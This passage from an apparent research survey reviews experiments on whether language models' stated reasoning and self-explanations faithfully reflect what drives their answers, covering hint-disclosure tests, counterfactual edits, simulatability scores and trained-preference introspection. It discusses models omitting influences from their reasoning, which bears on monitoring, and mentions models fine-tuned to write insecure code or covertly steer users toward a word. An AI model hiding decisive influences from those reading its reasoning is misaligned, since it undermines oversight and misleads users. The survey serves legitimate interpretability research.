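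Dhoot and Hao measured how often each model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference was positive for every model, from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint. With coded hints, the largest difference was 5 points. When models used a coded hint, they wrote out the decoding.

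This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor models by reading their reasoning, but the experiment can't show whether models are unable to use a hard hint silently or could do so but don't bother. A second experiment, with a wider set of puzzles, suggests that inability doesn't fully explain the result. Some models could solve some of the puzzles without writing anything (Claude Opus 4.8 could do the multi-digit multiplications), yet even then, when they followed a hint, they left it out of their reasoning no more than 30% of the time. Dhoot and Hao point out that if models disclose hints when they don't have to, further training could remove the habit.

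### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Barez and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion from the early experiments, arguing that a chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. In their view, people can rely on an explanation only if its steps are sound, causally relevant and complete. A step is causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer, and the steps are complete if they disclose all the relevant causes.

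They then collect evidence that chains of thought fail each condition. The hint experiments show failures of completeness. For soundness, they cite cases in which a model silently corrects its own mistake. For example, it might work out the long side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's, so the model must have computed something that it didn't write down. For causal relevance, they describe deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, after which the model still answers 12.

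Barez and colleagues also give a reason to expect such failures. A transformer runs many partial computations in parallel, and several of them may lead to the same answer. For example, it may simultaneously recall the square root of 144 as a fact, calculate it, and match it to similar problems. Text presents steps one at a time, so it can describe at most a few of these routes. They call the resulting text a partial account written after the fact, and recommend continuing to use chains of thought for communication but not treating them as sufficient evidence without further checks.

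The claim that a chain of thought is not sufficient seems right. Clear cases in which a convincing chain left out a decisive influence are enough to establish it, and the hint experiments supply thousands. However, the argument about parallel routes helps Barez and colleagues less than it appears to. If a model has several routes to an answer, deleting a step it used may leave the answer unchanged because another route takes over. The condition of causal relevance would then reject a true explanation. If no short text can cover every route, every readable explanation is incomplete, so an omission alone doesn't distinguish a bad explanation from a good one. They partly allow for this by saying that an explanation need not match the internal computation one to one.

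### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava build their reply on that last point in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025; conference version July 2026). They argue that hint experiments count both incomplete and unfaithful reasoning as failures, although the two faults are different. Suppose a model chooses C partly because a professor recommended it and partly because C fits the patient's symptoms. If its reasoning mentions only the symptoms, the reasoning is incomplete, but what it says is true. If the symptoms played no part in the choice and the model wrote about them only to support the professor's answer, the reasoning is unfaithful.

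They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three question sets. At least 80% of the reasoning texts behind switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the texts that left it out. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the text had mattered. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

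These tests show that the reasoning had some effect on the answer, but not that it accurately explains why the model answered as it did, which is what a user who asks for reasons wants to know.

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava introduced a measure called faithful@k. If a model would mention the hint but often leaves it out to save space, they reasoned, then more attempts should produce an explanation that includes it. They had the model answer each hinted question 128 times and kept the $n$ attempts that switched to the hinted answer. If $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

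$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they averaged over questions. With the professor hint, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata, or with black squares that marked the suggested option, extra attempts made little difference to the small models. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three kinds of hint, but most with the professor.

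They conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on output. But their experiment increased the "budget" by allowing more attempts, not longer ones. They decided against asking for longer texts because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could make it behave abnormally. The limited evidence on length gives their conclusion little support. Chen and colleagues found that the texts that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, and Young found no consistent relation between a model's typical length and its disclosure rate.

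The measure also rises steeply even when disclosure is rare. If 4 of a question's 40 switched answers mention the hint, a user who sees one explanation has a 10% chance of learning about it, but faithful@16 is 88%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if disclosure were occasional luck, the curves for different hints would all rise similarly, and they don't. But the same formula gives a nearly flat curve for a hint that a model almost never mentions, so different rates of disclosure could explain the difference.

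The scoring is also a problem, because the model that judged whether a text used the hint did poorly against the researchers' own labels. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real by those labels, and it found only 31% of the real ones. A single false alarm in 16 attempts is enough to count as a success. The tests with dots and forgotten steps are more reliable, since the researchers repeated them on texts with no hint words and got the same results.

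Their best evidence comes from a fourth experiment, which measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let $p(x, r)$ be the probability that the model gives to the hinted option after reading question $x$ and reasoning $r$. Write $x_h$ for the question with the hint, and $r_h$ for the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the hint but did not mention it. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

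$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, r) - p(x, r), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, r_h) - p(x, r).$$

The indirect effect is the change in the model's answer when it reads the reasoning that the hint produced but never sees the hint. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted option for all three small models on all three question sets, often by about as much as the hint itself did. With metadata, the direct effect was usually larger. At least the professor hint, then, influenced the answer partly by changing the reasoning.

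This corrects the view that chains of thought only justify answers a model has already settled on. But a chain of thought can still be a poor explanation. If the professor's opinion made the model look for arguments for C, and those arguments then led it to C, the text correctly gives the second cause but omits the first. For a patient who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on the symptoms or on somebody's opinion, the omitted cause is the important one. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove unfaithfulness, and their evidence supports that claim.

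### From planted hints to ordinary questions

A disclosure rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed the answer, so it doesn't measure how often explanations mislead, even within the experiment. In Young's study, the hint about the model's earlier answer had the lowest disclosure rate, but it rarely changed the answer and led to an undisclosed switch in about 7% of the runs that included it. The figure was about 11% for the unauthorized-access hint, which had the highest disclosure rate but changed the answer far more often. Dhoot and Hao likewise found that the models most likely to follow a hint were not the ones most likely to leave it out of their explanations.

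Ordinary questions differ from these in ways that could raise or lower the disclosure rate. Most contain no hint, and few are multiple-choice. Many also require more written work, which seems to favour disclosure. But many everyday influences are harder for a model to name than a planted hint, which is a sentence or a tag. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the models hardly ever cited tone or ethnicity when their decisions flipped. Those experiments used different models and scoring, so they are only loosely comparable with Young's 69.7%, but they give no reason to think that models disclose everyday influences as readily as they disclose a professor's opinion.

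## Experiments that change the input and test the explanation

Experimenters can also test a model's explanation of an ordinary answer, one given without a planted hint, because the explanation implies something about how the model would answer if the input were different. If a model rejects a job candidate and gives the candidate's biology degree as the reason, a computing degree in the same résumé should improve the candidate's chances. Anyone can check this by changing the degree and running the model again.

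### Checking a model against itself

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, called this a self-consistency check. They tried it on five open models from 2023 and asked for explanations in three forms that a rerun can check:

- Counterfactual: the model edits the text so that its answer should flip.
- Feature attribution: the model lists the words it needs in order to answer, and the experimenters replace those words with a marker that says "redacted".
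- Redaction: the model blanks out the necessary words itself.

If the model has picked the right words to remove, it should be unable to classify the remaining text, so the experimenters also let it answer "unknown".

In one case, Llama2 70B judged a résumé unsuitable for a senior software job. The experimenters asked it for an edit of five words or fewer that would make it judge the résumé suitable, and it changed a biology degree to a computer science degree. When they showed it the edited résumé in a new session, it judged the résumé suitable. The new session matters because in the old one, the model might have given that answer just because of the earlier request.

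The results varied by model and task. Llama2 70B's edits worked consistently only on film reviews. Its word lists worked only on two other tasks, one about whether one text implies another and one with simple artificial stories. Mistral 7B was much better than the other models at listing the words that mattered in film reviews. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama2 70B, so unlucky phrasing alone does not explain its failures. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the three forms of explanation, for example in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025).

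A model can also pass such a test without knowing anything about itself. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model will be consistent with itself if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies a text and when it edits one. Anyone can correctly guess that changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review will make almost any competent classifier label it positive.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) used a finer test for explanations that list important words. In one example, they gave Llama 3 8B a review saying that a film only hinted at being fun. The model called the review negative and named "Alas, these are only hints" as the most important phrase. The researchers blanked out a fifth of the text at a time, starting with the words the model had named, and noted when its answer changed. Then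 they repeated the process in reverse order. If the model has named the right words, its answer should change early in the first run and late in the second.

The models' choices resembled the passages human annotators had marked but did not fully match what drove the answers. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found the same in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and described the word lists as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about people.

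The models' edits also often failed to change the answer. Randl and colleagues propose having the model write many edits at a high temperature and keeping one that works. If each edit has a 30% chance of flipping the answer, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. A successful edit really does flip the model's answer, but we know this only from rerunning the model on the edited input. The model's explanation contributes only candidate edits, which another model could also write.

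### Larger models and better edits

Other studies have also found that the edits are unreliable. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar tested seven models on six datasets. Most could produce an edited text, but often the edit did not change the model's answer as intended.

Larger models seem to be better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. Each model classified film reviews and pairs of sentences, edited them to flip its own answers, and then classified the edited texts. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points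 higher. That trend can't continue for long, because six doublings already add 72 points and the rate can't exceed 100%.

The larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may instead read and write more like people, in which case they would pass the test through the imitation that Madsen and colleagues described. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

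Another of their results is easier to interpret. In one condition, the model first had to name the key evidence for its answer and then edit that evidence. Its edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they flipped the answer less often. The extra step made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so it would have looked like an improvement to a researcher who measured only agreement with people.

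### How far the edit goes

An edit that flips a model's answer may still reveal little about the model. If a model predicts that a small house will sell for less than $1.5 million, turning it into a mansion will change the prediction, but the owner won't learn which smaller changes would have been enough. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far each edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked.

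To find the smallest edit, they used questions with only two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and put every combination of values to the model. This gave them a complete map of its answers. They defined the distance between two inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other. The excess distance of an edit is then

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M),$$

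where $z$ is the original input, $z'$ is the model's edit, and $z_M$ is the nearest input that gets the other answer.

When researchers asked seven models for an edit that would flip the answer, nearly all the edits worked, but most changed the input much more than necessary. The edits from OpenAI's o3 always flipped the answer, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for questions about income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to make a house expensive enough to flip the answer, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

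When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change a model's prediction, the models often proposed edits that were too small. On the income questions, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. For example, a model might predict a low income for a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade, propose changing the age to 55, and then still predict a low income for the 55-year-old. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of attempts produced a smallest successful edit.

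The researchers ruled out the possibility that a model's answers vary too much to have a stable line between them. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning showed a possible cause of the failures. In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, it never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the line belonged to some other model. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

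Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. This seems to contradict the result on size, but the two tasks differ. Changing one or two strong words can switch a film review between positive and negative, so an edit can alter very little text and still go far beyond the point where the answer flips. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, which doesn't show whether an edit went too far in this way. With numbers, a model has to know the point at which its own answer changes. Larger models may therefore be better at finding the right words to change without knowing much more about how large a change they need.

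### Influences that explanations leave out

The experimenter, rather than the model, can also choose what to change, including things that the explanation doesn't mention. Matton gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. In one, it favoured the younger woman for her problem-solving skills, and in another, the older woman for her age and experience.

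To turn such comparisons into a score, Matton has a second language model list the concepts in a question and write versions in which one concept is different. The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers to the changed versions and its answers to the original:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x')\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}.$$

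Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ is one of the $n$ changed versions, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$. For gender in the nursing example, this is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30\ln(0.30/0.74)$, or about 0.42. If the swap had not changed the probabilities, the result would be 0.

The score also uses the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, which was 0% for gender. Matton defines faithfulness as the correlation, across all the concepts in a question, between their causal effects and how often the explanations cite them. A few answers to one question give a noisy estimate, so Matton assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset and pools the data on that basis.

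Using this method, Matton found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all hid the influence of safety measures on the models' answers to questions about social bias. On medical questions, the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. Findings like these are more useful than a single score because someone who knows, for example, that a model's explanations hide the effect of gender can avoid using the model to compare men with women.

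The score is a correlation, so it doesn't reflect how often the explanations mention the concepts overall. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the explanations mention them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. The correlation would be perfect, even though a user would almost never hear about any of them.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A more general test, called simulatability, is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with other inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied it to language models' explanations of themselves in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). According to Madsen and colleagues, people found the explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they supported predictions.

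Choosing the new input is difficult. In an example from that work, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is faithful, the observer also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, later extended the approach from yes-or-no questions to news summaries and medical suggestions.

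*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the house-price study, wanted a replacement for hint experiments, which they believe are losing their value. If a model ignores a hint, there is no influence to disclose, so the experiments can measure less as models get better at ignoring hints. The team calls this the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its report on that model, Anthropic conceded that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

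Dhoot and Hao's results for GPT-5.5 show that the signal has not vanished everywhere. But it is true that a test shouldn't depend on a flaw that developers are trying to remove. Simulatability tests avoid this problem because any useful model changes its answer when the relevant facts change.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
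2. The researchers pick a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the second answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who quit, income, bank marketing and the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. Five models served as predictors. Each explanation included a list of the most important factors. The models wrote some explanations before the answer and others after it.

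Most of the second cases were real records. The researchers see this as an advantage over editing one concept at a time, which can produce nonsense. When they applied Matton's method to these datasets, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer to an impossible case may reveal little about how it handles realistic ones.

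The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the share of correct predictions, with or without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. In other words, the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means that they made prediction perfect, and a negative score means that they made it worse.

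All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. These are the results for six of them. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
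| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations from the smallest models helped least, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards, scored highest. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for the user (135 words on average) supported better predictions than the full chains of thought (722 words), perhaps because the useful parts are harder to find in a longer text.

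Models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the predictors' accuracy by 12 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers, although the ratings did not indicate whether the answers were correct. The difference was consistent in the commercial models, so users of at least those models could treat a low rating as a warning about the explanation.

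### What the gain consists of

These results show that self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, which some critics had doubted. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 percentage points from the explanations, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained only about 5 because they predicted better to begin with.

Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' excessive tendency to assume that the answer would change when the second case differed from the first. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. An explanation could produce some of this reduction just by making the first answer sound firm, without identifying the right reasons for it.

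The benefit varied greatly by subject. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes but 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models made predictions worse. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, two models scored 9% and 3%. The explanations were therefore least informative on moral and social questions, where people may especially want to know a model's reasons.

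In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not take an active step that kills people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women, both models chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that they would continue again. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but it is suggestive that both made the same switch.

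The 5% to 15% of explanations counted as highly misleading include every case in which all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

It also isn't always clear which reason an explanation left out. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as an executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted a lower income for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but since both had changed, the pair doesn't show which one made the difference. Matton's method of changing one concept at a time would show it. Across the income dataset, changing education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more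 common, but changing race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues infer that most failures come from the difficulty of describing how the relevant facts combine, rather than from an attempt to hide bias.

### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. With the substitutes, the NSG fell most for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%, and least for the Gemma models, from 35.0% to 33.2%.

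In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had been hired, and Claude stressed her low salary in an entry-level job. A second case described a similar employee who had been there longer and had more education. GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

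Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the other models were explaining their own answers, not those of the model under test, and had not seen how that model answered other questions. The experiment shows that explanations are partly specific to the model that wrote them, but it does not show that an outsider would explain that model less well.

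A model can also give a specific explanation without inspecting its internal states. The researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about their own behaviour in training. A model might also give weight to recent hiring both when it makes predictions about employees who quit and when it explains those predictions. Its explanation would then match its behaviour for the same reason that a person's general opinions match theirs.

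In every family, an explanation from an unrelated model produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain or more. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore the sort of reason any capable model would give for that answer, rather than something specific to the model they were predicting.

### Objections to changing the input

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on changed inputs are unsuitable for self-explanations because language models violate all three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind such tests.

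One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a single model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. An answer that changes after an edit might therefore have changed without it. Researchers can solve this by running each version many times, as in the nursing example.

Random variation in a model's answers also lowers simulatability scores, because random answers can't be reliably predicted. To estimate how much, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the real scores were about 35%, so random variation accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it. Their method is unfair to honest explanations that a choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2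 sometimes said this about its choice in a moral dilemma, and a single answer to the second question can't confirm or refute it.

A second assumption is that a model treats similar inputs similarly as long as its reasoning is similar. But a missing comma can change a language model's answer. An experimenter who replaces "biology" with "computer science" changes both the meaning and the wording, and either could change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring sensitivity to wording separately. If harmless rewordings change 8% of a model's answers and a meaningful edit changes 10%, the edit provides very little evidence that the change in meaning affected the answers.

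Simulatability tests are less exposed to this, because both cases in a pair come from the same template and differ only in the words for the changed features. Mayne and colleagues also instructed Qwen 3 32B to act as a general assistant, a professional or a specialist, and the NSG stayed between 26% and 30% across the three versions. Still, a model that reacts to the wording of a feature rather than its meaning will be hard to predict from any explanation, and its explanations will score poorly for that reason.

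The remaining assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently, so removing an important part should change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models sometimes still label a text positive or negative after all the words that express feeling have been removed. Unnatural text can also make a model refuse to answer, and text written by a model may contain patterns that the same model recognises.

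This is a serious problem for tests that blank out words. Suppose a model names "superb" as the reason for a positive label, and the label stays positive when that word is blanked out. "Superb" may never have mattered, but the model may also have recognised the film, or the rest of the review may have been enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an unchanged answer can be evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, just as it isn't when reasoning steps are deleted.

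The objection is much weaker against simulatability tests, which remove nothing and present complete, realistic cases. (Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote because they see it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.) However, the observer may predict from general knowledge and ignore the explanation, a related concern that Madsen and colleagues raised about human observers. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation partly corrects for this, but an explanation can still raise accuracy by prompting the observer to use general knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes. The success of explanations borrowed from other models suggests that this happens often.

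### Good predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can support good predictions and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose the vertebra network, which may rely on the kidneys, came with the explanation that it uses the ribs, as radiologists do. In most patients, both methods identify the same vertebra, so a radiologist who believed the explanation would predict the network's labels very well. The radiologist would need a correct explanation for patients with unusual kidneys, but the error would appear only in those patients.

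Real records make this more likely, because features that are correlated in life are also correlated in the data. Suppose a model judges income by age, but its explanation cites job title. If older people tend to have the senior titles, the explanation will often predict the model's answers correctly. Artificial edits can vary age and title separately, though some of the resulting people are implausible. So the realistic cases that Mayne and colleagues prefer are better for testing whether an explanation will serve a user in practice, while Matton's edits are better for identifying which feature the model used.

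Neither kind of test examines the process inside the model. If two models give the same answers to every input an experimenter tries, the same explanation will get the same score for both, even if one calculates the answers and the other has memorised them. A true explanation can also score badly. "I had it memorised" may accurately describe how a model found the value of 5!, but it does little to help an observer predict what the model will say about 23!.

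## Experiments where the truth about the model is known

If an explanation predicts a model's answers but names the wrong cause, a researcher who doesn't know the real cause can't detect the error. One solution is to train a preference into a model without ever stating it, then ask the model what it prefers and mark the reply right or wrong. Researchers can also measure how a model behaves and ask it about that behaviour. A hint planted in the prompt is also a known cause, but the model can read it, whereas a trained preference appears nowhere in the conversation.

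### Preferences with random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score

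$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled to the attribute's range. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

The options below come from one of the study's prompts, about which of two central vacuum systems Jason Bourne would prefer. The weights and ranges are invented to show the calculation.

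| Attribute | System A | System B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | −40 | +18.8 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | +0.15 | +80 | +12.0 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | +0.40 | +10 | +4.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | +0.40 | −70 | −28.0 |
| Filtration (percent) | 97 | 95 | +0.20 | +30 | +6.0 |

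The contributions add up to 12.8, so this Bourne chooses A. He likes weak suction, noise and short hoses. The researchers used random weights because a model that relied on common sense would then wrongly report that Bourne wants a quiet machine.

After training, the researchers had each model make 50 new choices per character and worked out from these which weights it was really using. These weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). The researchers also asked each model ten times per character how heavily it was weighting each attribute, and averaged the replies. They did this in separate sessions, where the model could not see its choices and so could not infer its weights from them.

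The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports, without the fine-tuning, hardly correlated with these weights, at .10 and −.01. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned something about the preferences that they could report, though not very precisely. A correlation of .54 could result, for example, if a model reported weights of 25, 70, −30, −35 and −30 for Bourne, in the order of the table. It would have the two strongest preferences right, for noise and against long hoses, but the direction of the other three wrong. The study's figures pool 500 weights, so the reports on single characters could be better or worse than this.

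Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. According to the paper, the highest correlation found in people on such tasks is about .80. That is much better than what Nisbett and Wilson found for human self-report, perhaps because the attributes are in plain view and everyone knows that they matter.

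The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not installed. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using their own ideas of what each would want. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This transfer matters in practice because most of what people want to know about a model is not something they installed. But it is harder to interpret because these weights are not random. A model's choices and reports could both be based on common assumptions about cereal, and another model with the same assumptions might report the weights equally well. The second round of training may have taught the models to turn such assumptions into more accurate numbers.

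### Tendencies that the training never described

The method of installing a tendency and then asking about it comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which used broader tendencies. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of its experiments with open models:

- Risky choices. The training examples favour, say, a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The model must then answer questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?"
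- Insecure code. The model learns to write programs with security flaws, and the researchers ask whether its code is secure.
- A word game. The model learns to steer a conversation until the user says a particular word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself. The researchers then ask which word it wants the user to say.

The training examples did not describe the tendency in any of these cases, but Betley and colleagues found that the models could still describe it. When Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the work, with ordinary fine-tuning, 100% of replies showed awareness of the tendency for risk, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two words in the game.

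These replies are cruder than Plunkett's numbers, and a model could produce them in a simpler way. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) suggests that the text a model is first trained on may already connect unsafe code with statements about writing unsafe code. Fine-tuning the model on unsafe code could then make those statements more likely too, without the model examining itself.

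Another result from Bozoukov and colleagues fits this suggestion. They reproduced nearly the whole effect without fine-tuning, by adding a single fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. The list for risk had almost nothing in common with the list for insecure code, and adding either one had little effect on the model's reports about the other tendency. So the models don't seem to have acquired a general ability to describe themselves. The same fixed change to the activations might make a model both take more risks and describe itself as risk-seeking.

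Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, use the term causal bypassing for this problem, in which training makes the report accurate without the state it describes causing the report. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already conceded that the match might come from "two different effects of the same training data". Plunkett's random weights rule out one form of bypassing, since no existing text connects Bourne with short hoses. But bypassing is still possible because, as Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may also have stored a fact such as "Bourne likes noise", which the model could look up when asked, without monitoring how it decides.

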